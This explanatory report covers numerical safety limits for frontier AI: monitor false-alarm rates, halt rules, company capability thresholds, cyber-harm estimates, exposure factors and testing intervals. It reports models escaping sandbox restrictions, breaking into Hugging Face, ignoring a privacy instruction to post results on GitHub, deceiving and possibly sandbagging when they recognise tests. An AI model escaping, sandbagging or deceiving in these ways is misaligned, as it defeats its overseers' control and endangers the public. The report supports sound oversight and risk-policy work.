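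Earlier warnings bring more false alarms, and the number of false alarms also grows with the number of things watched. Suppose a monitor reviews 100,000 agent tasks a day, catches the one real breach among them, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would produce about 1,000 false alerts for that one breach. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 167 hours of work a day, and reviewers who see so many false alerts may start to dismiss alerts unread.

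A second, more careful check that clears 95 percent of the false alerts would leave about 51, or eight and a half hours of work. OpenAI also monitors in stages, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A first screen that uses little compute allows some false alarms so that it misses less, and reviews that use more compute follow. Training runs of OpenAI's frontier models, and its staff's use of its coding tool Codex, skip the first screen and go straight to a reviewing model. OpenAI is moving towards reviewing both at least every 30 minutes. The 10,000 agents in the example would take 18 million actions in that time, so the interval between reviews can matter far more than the 35-second halt.

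Whether to stop automatically on an alert depends on the cost of a mistaken stop, c, and the harm that a justified one prevents, h. Stopping is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is real exceeds

**c / (c + h)**

If a mistaken pause costs $100 of lost computing and a real breach costs $1 million, the system should pause whenever the chance of a real breach is above about 1 in 10,000. The alerts above have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, well above that threshold, so they justify a pause even before the second check. If each pause costs $2,000, the break-even chance rises to about 1 in 500, and the same alerts no longer justify a pause without further review. Outsiders cannot do this calculation for OpenAI because, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the company has not published how often it stops jobs or how many of those stops were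 false alarms.

A mistaken stop can also be dangerous. A car that brakes hard for a shadow on the motorway may be hit from behind, so a drafter should set a limit on false stops as well as on missed ones.

### When stopping is not safe

The time budget assumes that the system has a safe state to reach. An airliner over the ocean has none until it lands, and a person with type 1 diabetes cannot go long without insulin, so switching off the pump creates another danger. Insulin software that loses its sensor signal commonly falls back on a preset steady dose. This is worse than normal operation, but it is simple and predictable, and it gives the person time to replace the sensor.

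If a car cannot reach a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval, ISO 26262 also allows the manufacturer to specify an emergency operation, such as steering on a backup motor, that keeps the car controllable until it can stop. The backup needs its own time limit because there is no second backup if it fails.

If a fallback would work only for a limited time, the drafter can limit how far the system gets from a safe state. Under American rules, a two-engine airliner must stay within 60 minutes' flying time of an adequate airport, at its one-engine speed, unless the FAA approves a longer distance. If an engine fails once in 50,000 hours, the chance of losing the second engine during a one-hour diversion is 1 in 50,000, and a three-hour diversion triples that chance. The FAA therefore requires more evidence of engine reliability before it approves longer routes.

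An AI agent can be in a similar position halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new system. Halting its output leaves the records split between the two systems and does not undo messages it has already sent. The operator can have the agent move the records in reversible batches of 500, so that a halt never leaves more than 500 records to put right. If the agent cannot reverse or divide a step, a person should approve it first, and the time budget should include the wait.

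## Setting capability thresholds for frontier AI models

Alarms and halts limit the damage once a model is running. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, must also decide beforehand whether a model is too dangerous to release, or even to continue training, without stronger protection. The harms that worry them most include biological attacks, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the loss of human control over AI. These are too rare or too new for anyone to calculate a rate, as an airline can for valve failures, and waiting for the first few cases would mean acting too late. Developers therefore base the limit on the model's capabilities, which testers can examine before any harm occurs.

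At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would treat a severe risk as intolerable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, compares 12 company policies. Nine contain capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

### Limits on computing power, capability and risk

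Computing power is the easiest quantity to limit because a developer knows it before training ends. The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues would use such limits only as a first filter, since computing power is a poor guide to danger. A capability threshold is a better guide, and testers can check whether a model has reached it. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm. It might require that a model not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

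Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled of these limits but think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

Suppose a company adopts the one-point limit. Its analysts estimate that 20 criminal groups a year attempt an attack on this scale and that each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, so the chance of at least one success is about 1 percent. A model that doubled each group's chance would raise the total to about 2 percent, an increase right at the limit. The company then asks security experts what task a model would have to complete on its own to double an attacker's chances, such as breaking into a simulated company network. That task becomes the capability threshold,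 and testers can give it to every new model without estimating the number of criminal groups again.

The result is only as reliable as the estimates. If 200 groups were trying, the same doubling would raise the chance from about 10 percent to 18 percent, more than eight times the increase the company meant to allow. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds, not determine them. They still see advantages in starting from risk, such as letting a company compare what it spends on preventing different harms.

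### The wording at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, but the comparison of company thresholds that Anterola and colleagues published twelve days later uses version 3.2. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026, but the table gives the wording of version 3.0. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025.

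| Area | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
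| Biological and chemical weapons | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons. Upper: replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Enough help to people with low to medium resources to add expected harm at severe scale | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human help |
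| Automated AI research | Replaces all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates | Critical: produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that its upper threshold for weapons, read literally, covered many existing models, because they already gave "significant help" to experts. Since May the threshold has depended on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need to recruit. Google DeepMind's new version adds tracked capability levels, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter frontierrisk. These trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, much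 as an alarm at 85 decibels comes before the legal limit of 90.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets different requirements for each capability level. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm worse, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model could open new routes to severe harm, so it needs those safeguards during development too. OpenAI still used these levels in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the GPT-6.2 Astra report, in which OpenAI classes the model as Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology, chemistry and AI self-improvement.

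Anterola and colleagues use two releases from April 2026 to show how much the wording of a company's policy matters. In a UK AI Security Institute test, a model attacks a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so any precautions were voluntary.

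Most of these thresholds lack parts that the linen cart's requirement had. "Significantly help" has no number attached, and no company's wording in the table includes a test that would show a breach. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive, so it asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. This is honest about the state of the science, but it makes it hard for an outsider to prove that a company has crossed its own threshold.

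### What the law counts as a catastrophe

According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident. These definitions specify how large the harm must be, but not how probable it may become before a company must stop. SB 53 also penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own published framework, so a company that sets loose thresholds is less likely to violate it.

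The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for several dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies must base these tiers on what their models can do and leave a safety margin. The code sets no threshold in deaths or dollars and lets each company choose the level of its own tiers.

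Company thresholds for biology cover much larger events than the American laws do. Anthropic's upper threshold concerns weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, and its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, leaving the legal definitions to separate documents. A biological attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California law, but a model that made such an attack much easier might stay below a threshold written for mass casualties.

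### Estimating the added harm from cyberattacks

Cybercrime happens often enough for incidents to be counted, which makes it the best domain for deriving a capability threshold from risk. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from each route of attack (attempts × success probability × harm per success), subtract the harm attackers would do without AI, and add up the results.

The baseline for the world without AI is an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, so a calculation based on reports alone would start far too low.

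The $500 billion is divided among ten routes. Stolen passwords account for $80 billion, based on 80 million attempts a year, of which 10 percent succeed, causing $10,000 of harm each. If AI let criminals make 10 percent more attempts and raised their success rate from 10 to 11 percent, the harm would be 88 million × 0.11 × $10,000, or $96.8 billion, an increase of $16.8 billion.

More complex attacks have several steps, and the probability of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given success at the earlier ones. Five steps with an 80 percent chance each give a 33 percent chance overall. If AI raised each step to 90 percent, the overall chance would nearly double, to 59 percent. If an attacker can try two independent ways into a network, with chances of 30 and 20 percent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 percent.

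Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if it were open to the public through an online service. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion would require a form of release that cuts exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access.

The total is not very reliable as a forecast, because the inputs are illustrative and Anterola and colleagues adjusted the ten routes to add up to $500 billion. About 73 percent of the added harm comes from simple fraud and common malware, where defenders also use AI, but the calculation leaves out the effect of their AI use. Without that 73 percent, the added harm is still about $18 billion.

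Comparing the total with the legal figure of $1 billion is a bigger problem, because the law counts damage from one incident, while the calculation adds up a year of mostly small ones. A hundred thousand frauds of $10,000 each cost $1 billion without any of them being a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat $1 billion only as a rough reference. A company that wanted to limit catastrophes would need to know the probability that a single attack causes more than $1 billion in damage, which the calculation for the ten routes does not give.

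The capability threshold they propose applies as soon as a model completes the 32-step network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). It does not depend on the dollar figures. No model had reached it before 2026. They prefer this threshold to one such as "more than 5 percent of attempts" because a company would have to defend the choice of 5 percent.

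Their statistical rule does not stop one lucky run from deciding the result, although that is its purpose. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval, calculated by the exact binomial method, to be above zero, which happens whenever a model succeeds even once. One lucky run in ten would therefore still cross the line. Ten attempts can also miss a real capability, since a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of failing all ten. They list the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 as below 5 percent because it failed all ten attempts, but the 95 percent upper bound is 26 percent by the method behind the rule of three. More attempts would help with both errors, as they did for the cart.

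### Why biology yields no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and stopped before reaching a figure. Every term in the cyber calculation is backed by some data, such as breach reports or results from simulated networks. Sophisticated modern biological attacks have been so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each term, but there are no attack data to correct their estimates.

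An attack can be divided into six stages, from planning to evading detection. Current models help most with stages where information is the obstacle, such as planning. The others depend on materials and on skill gained through practice. The overall chance of success therefore cannot exceed the chance of completing the hardest stage. If a novice has a 50 percent chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1 percent chance of completing everything after that, perfect advice on planning only raises the overall chance from 0.5 to 1 percent. Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on this limit for long, because laboratory automation and specialised design tools are already lowering the practical barriers. Attackers may also have more than one way to complete some stages, which makes their chance of success higher than a calculation that assumes only one way per stage.

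Measurements of the complete process are scarce and noisy. Anthropic ran trials that compared how well people wrote laboratory plans with and without its models. Claude Opus 4 improved their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Testers judged the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported no confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether the models were approaching the warning level or the difference was due to chance. By contrast, leading models score about 52 percent on a test of practical virology knowledge, while experts score about 22 percent.

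Independent testing has not settled the matter. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model was highly capable, with mixed changes from its predecessors and no distinct jump in biological ability.

Anterola and colleagues describe the threshold they would set if they had the data. Experts would estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at the stages that now hold attackers back, and the model would cross the threshold when the combined increase passed a factor fixed in advance, such as 2. Until someone collects those estimates, any probability of AI-assisted biological attack that a company publishes is its experts' opinion, and the company should present it that way.

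### Measuring the speed of AI research

Automated AI research has no single route to harm. It could make every other danger arrive sooner, before defenders are ready. Anterola and colleagues therefore leave harm out of the calculation and limit speed. In their proposal, a model crosses the threshold if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months:

**(new model's score − earlier model's score) ÷ time between them ≥ 5 × trend**

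Anthropic defines its threshold as a doubled rate of progress, which over a year produces one extra year's worth. OpenAI defines its threshold as a fivefold rate, which produces four extra months' worth each month, or one extra year's worth in three months.

The two thresholds match only at those durations. If progress ran at four times the trend for a whole year, it would gain three extra years of progress. That is three times what Anthropic's threshold requires, but it would not trigger the fivefold rule. Because the fivefold rule triggers late, it suits a minimum standard that every company could accept. Anthropic's version 3.4 widens the difference between the two by setting its threshold at double the fastest pace that AI progress sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. If that pace was 1.5 times the long-run trend, the threshold would be three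 times the trend.

Anterola and colleagues tested the rule on Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on a composite index of many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 on the index 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 44 points a year, 2.7 times the trend of 16, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. It gained about seven months of progress beyond the trend.

Anthropic calculated these scores itself from its own selection of benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable with the index's public scores. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the measured speed of progress depends little on which benchmarks the index includes, but they add that this will need to be checked again as new benchmarks are added.

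According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed that companies use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a shared threshold. The proposal does not specify the level of the threshold. OpenAI also published how its own perplexity scores had changed over time.

Text prediction is a narrower measure than an index of many benchmarks, and a fivefold speed-up in one does not necessarily mean a fivefold speed-up in the other. A usable rule has to name its measure before anyone sees the results and use the same measure for everyone.

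Neither measure identifies the cause of faster progress. A company may speed up because its researchers found better methods or because it bought more computing power, whether or not AI contributed. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually fast progress calls for extra safeguards whatever its cause, since it also makes the other dangers arrive sooner. A rule that ignores cause will sometimes trigger because a company bought more chips, which seems acceptable.

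The rule also lags, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model existed. Any speed-up the model causes will appear only in its successors' scores. Measures of how much research AI can do would give earlier warning. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of research tasks that agents complete on their own rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13 to 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

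### Why tests can understate a capability

A capability threshold protects people only if the test reveals what the model can do. Testers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model's best performance, and METR found provisions for it in only 7 of the 12 policies it reviewed.

A model can score low because the test gives it too few tokens or because the evaluators use poor technique. On the simulated network attack, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails within the threshold's budget may therefore succeed for an attacker who spends more. On technique, Anthropic admitted in 2024, in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), that some of its evaluations had lacked basic methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the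 risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

Safeguards can also make a model seem less capable than it is, because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to. SecureBio therefore tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards as well as the version that the public would use. Testing only the public version would show a developer how well its safeguards worked, but little about what an attacker could do after getting past them.

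The hardest problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. According to the OpenAI report that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognises a test could perform worse on purpose, and a larger budget would not correct for that. Anterola and colleagues list this as one possible reason for Claude Opus 4.6's lower result in the biology trials.

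Tests can also overstate a model's capability when the model has seen the questions during training. Astra, the OpenAI model that preceded GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens.

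### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

Because a low score may be wrong, developers have begun to use a "cannot rule out" rule, under which they treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the evidence shows that it has not. The hospital likewise assumes that a new linen cart is too dangerous until it has completed 30,000 clean encounters.

OpenAI applied the rule to Astra while the model was still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, announced that after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. A White House official told Axios that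 OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. With experts directing the assessment, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before tightening its controls, Astra would have spent those 25 days under the weaker ones.

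The precaution delayed OpenAI's training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, though the July break-in at Hugging Face also prompted both.

The break-even formula for an automatic stop also shows whether such a cost is worth paying. If early safeguards cost $50 million and going without them on a model that is Critical would cause $1 billion of expected harm, the developer should act once the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 50 ÷ 1,050, or about 5 percent. OpenAI has not published the probability at which it would act. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 2 percent chance or a 40 percent one, so two companies using the same words could act at very different points. A drafter should state the probability, or at least the test results, that would count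 as ruling the capability out.

Developers have used the rule for biology too. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower weapons threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High later that year, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. But the rule becomes less useful for distinguishing between models as they improve. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Once a company can no longer rule out a threshold for any new model, it has to treat every new model as having crossed it, and safety depends on how good the safeguards are.

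### Does AI have the data for such limits?

Critics of numerical limits for AI contrast it with aviation, where a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours is meaningful because engineers have decades of records on parts and accidents. AI developers have only a few years of records, on models that they replace every few months. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this criticism, so they would not let a risk estimate alone determine whether a model is released.

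Aviation's figure initially rested on less data than the objection suggests, only a rough accident rate from the 1960s and an assumed number of failure conditions. Millions of flights later showed whether aircraft built to the limit were safe enough. Cyber risk estimates could be corrected in the same way. Companies, insurers and police already record attacks, and Anterola and colleagues expect the incident reports that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require to improve their estimates. Estimates of biological risk can't be corrected this way, and nobody should want the data that would make it possible, so the objection to precise risk figures holds for biology.

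Uncertainty about risk does not rule out capability thresholds, because a tester can establish that a model completed a simulated network attack without knowing how many criminals would copy it. Some conclusions about risk also hold across a wide range of guesses. If cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, the estimated added harm from an openly available model falls from $67.9 billion to about $13.6 billion, still far above the $1 billion reference. This addresses only doubt about the starting figure, because the assumed effect of AI on each route remains a guess.

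Aviation regulators grade software faults by their consequences and demand more rigorous development and checking as the consequences get worse, rather than setting a failure rate for software. OpenAI's High and Critical levels work similarly, with stricter safeguards for the higher level. But an aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse certification, while at OpenAI an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and the company's leaders decide.

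## Limiting exposure to a model that may have crossed a threshold

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026, before it knew whether the model was Critical. It could not make Astra less capable, but it could give it fewer chances to do damage. Developers can do this mainly by restricting who uses a model, what the model can reach, how fast anyone can use it and how long it runs between tests.

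Many companies decide in advance which test results will lead to which restrictions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a pattern in which a model that crosses a lower threshold may be released only to verified users, and one that crosses a higher threshold may be withheld from the public entirely. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its cyber abilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would let people use deliberately limited learning tools anonymously, ask users of stronger research systems to register, and open frontier models only to vetted organisations. Developers of frontier models would also keep the power to monitor, slow down, cut off, patch and retire them.

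### The four caps in practice

A developer can limit exposure to a model by restricting who may use it. In April 2025 OpenAI began offering organisations that use its API a check against a government-issued ID, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts* (2025). Each ID can verify one organisation every 90 days, so one ID can verify only about four a year. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, objected that criminals can hijack accounts that have already been verified.

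A developer can limit exposure by restricting what the model can reach. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped the research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company then restored code execution in a more limited form and assessed each job before letting it resume. OpenAI also removed shared services that a model might exploit and cut back accounts' permanent permissions.

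A rate limit slows attackers down, though it doesn't make any single attack less likely to succeed. An account limited to 5 million tokens a day would need 20 days for one 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network attack, which gives monitors that long to notice.

The longer a model runs, the more chances it has to take an unwanted action. If a model takes one once in 100,000 steps on average, a task of 1,000 steps has a 1 percent chance of including one, and a task of 50,000 steps has a 39 percent chance. Tests made up of short tasks would miss most of this risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access.

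### The exposure factor

Anterola and colleagues combine several of these caps into one number. The exposure factor is the harm a model enables under one form of release, relative to its harm when open to the public through an online service. Anterola and colleagues build it from five parts:

**exposure factor = access × capability kept × throughput × detection failure + leakage**

Access is the share of would-be attackers who can reach the model. Capability kept is how much of the dangerous ability remains after the safeguards are applied, throughput is how much the attackers can use it, and detection failure is the share of misuse that monitors miss. Leakage covers routes around all of these, such as an insider or a stolen copy of the model.

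Suppose a company admits 2 percent of would-be attackers, leaves the model's abilities intact, halves the amount of use and misses half of the misuse. Multiplying these gives 0.02 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, and if leakage adds 0.009, the factor is 0.014. Halving the share of attackers admitted would lower it to 0.0115, while halving the leakage would lower it to 0.0095. Better identity checks cannot reduce leakage, so past a certain point the company should focus on protecting the model from theft.

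For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, with its estimated $67.9 billion of added cyber harm a year, the largest exposure that keeps the harm below $1 billion is

**$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 0.0147, or about 1.5 percent of public exposure**

A benchmark of $500 million would halve that to about 0.74 percent. The table gives estimates for five forms of release. The last column is calculated from the annual figures and assumes that harm builds up evenly from the first day, although attackers would need time to adopt a new tool.

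| Form of release | Exposure factor | Added harm per year | Time to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, which anyone can download | 2 | $135.8 billion | 2.7 days |
| Public online service | 1 | $67.9 billion | 5.4 days |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | 9.3 days |
| Approved users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | About 3 years |
| The company's own staff only | Near 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Over 100 years |

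The factor for approved users varies widely with the attacker. It is 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who rarely pass an identity check, and 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. Weighted by the harm each group would do, the overall factor is about 0.005, a third of what the $1 billion benchmark permits.

### How far to trust the 1.5 percent

Anterola and colleagues chose the factors without data and describe them as targets for auditors to check. The conclusion about approved users depends heavily on one factor, the 0.009 for criminal groups skilled enough to take over company networks. Those groups account for about half of the $0.32 billion, and the total would pass $1 billion if their factor were 0.05. To tell those two values apart, an auditor would need to know how often false identities pass the screening, how often users get around a model's refusals, and how often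 criminals take over approved accounts. Much of that evidence may not be public.

The permitted exposure also depends on how much cybercrime would cost without AI. A company could permit 7.4 percent of public exposure if that cost is $100 billion a year, but only 0.7 percent if it is $1 trillion. If defensive AI, which the calculation leaves out, cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from simple fraud and common malware, the total added harm would fall to $30.7 billion and the permitted exposure would rise to 3.3 percent. Public access fails the benchmark under all of these assumptions. Release to approved users passes, but at the top of the range for cybercrime its estimated harm reaches $0.63 billion, which is too close to the limit when the estimate relies on factors that nobody has measured.

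Anterola and colleagues warn that California's $1 billion refers to one incident, not a year's total, so the 1.5 percent is not a legal limit. Staying within it does not show that a billion-dollar attack is unlikely. Screening is least effective against the attackers most able to carry out such an attack, whose factor is 90 times that of low-skilled criminals. A drafter worried about catastrophes should set a separate exposure limit for those attackers, because their share of the annual total is tiny.

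### One model under two names

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic limits exposure by restricting the capability that Fable's users get and the number of people who get Mythos. This lets most customers use the model for ordinary work without waiting for approval. However, Fable's users interact with the full model behind its safeguards, so public exposure depends on how well those safeguards work. Anterola and colleagues assume that ordinary filters remove only 40 to 55 percent of the exposure, which would leave a model of Mythos Preview's ability far above the $1 billion benchmark. Anthropic's safeguards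 may be much better, but they would have to remove more than 98 percent of the exposure to meet the benchmark.

### Research, staff use and release at OpenAI

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches outside customers, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In the research stage, models run in isolated environments with no live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out. The company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it is less sure how the model will behave. Employees then use the model for practical work. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, they can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems, so more depends on the model's own behaviour.

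The first stage failed on 20 September 2026, when a research model got past its internet restrictions through a mistake in the set-up of DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which cut their exposure to zero, and resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The pause was reasonable because the isolation itself had failed, and other models in the same environment might have found the same gap.

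During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A drafter can use the idea now by listing the evidence that would end a pause next to the rule for pausing.

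OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. The decision came after safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. Capability thresholds alone might not have stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model can be too unreliable to release without being more capable than one already in use.

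Monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security. If a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule will also stop some harmless research.

### Use inside the company is still exposure

Anterola and colleagues put the exposure from internal use near zero because they count only people who might misuse the model, such as insiders and thieves. In the July incidents at OpenAI, however, the models acted on their own. Some broke into Hugging Face. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, another model, which OpenAI had disclosed the day before, ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, broke out onto the internet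 and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The public had no access to any of these models.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher writing in the publication Transformer, compared the danger of internal testing to an aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were never passengers. Testers often work with versions that lack the public model's safeguards, so an insider or intruder who takes control of one can get more dangerous help than any customer could. An exposure limit for internal use therefore has to count the model's own actions as well as its users. It could restrict how many agents run, which systems they can reach and how many steps they take without review.

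California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its internal testing. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports his allegation that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI has called the attack a warning shot and says it is strengthening its safeguards.

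### How long a problem can stay unknown

A dangerous ability that a test has missed can stay hidden until the next test, like an aircraft fault between inspections, so the interval between tests limits how long the developer can be wrong. Dangerous abilities can also appear after release, when users build better tools around the model or use more computing power on each task. METR found that nine of the 12 company policies it compared set requirements for how often to test.

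The acceptable time between tests depends on how the model is released. Suppose a first test misses an ability like that of Mythos Preview and the next test is three months later. At the estimated rates, the expected harm in the meantime is about $17 billion if the service is public and $80 million if only approved users have access. Even with weekly tests, the expected harm from the public service would exceed $1 billion, so more frequent testing cannot replace restricting access.

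Calendar intervals also become too long when progress speeds up. On the index that Anterola and colleagues use, a developer on the long-run trend gains about 8 points in six months. At the pace measured up to Mythos Preview, 8 points took about 66 days. A company that tests its newest model every six months would make nearly three times as much progress between tests at the faster pace as on the long-run trend. Setting the interval in units of progress avoids this.

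Outside testers can catch what a company's own tests miss. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its models and internal systems. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. The planned work concentrates on model behaviour and monitoring and doesn't include checks on customer screening or stolen accounts, so the least certain parts of the exposure factor would remain unmeasured.

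Once a company knows about a serious incident, the law limits how long it can keep the knowledge to itself.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting to the authorities |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

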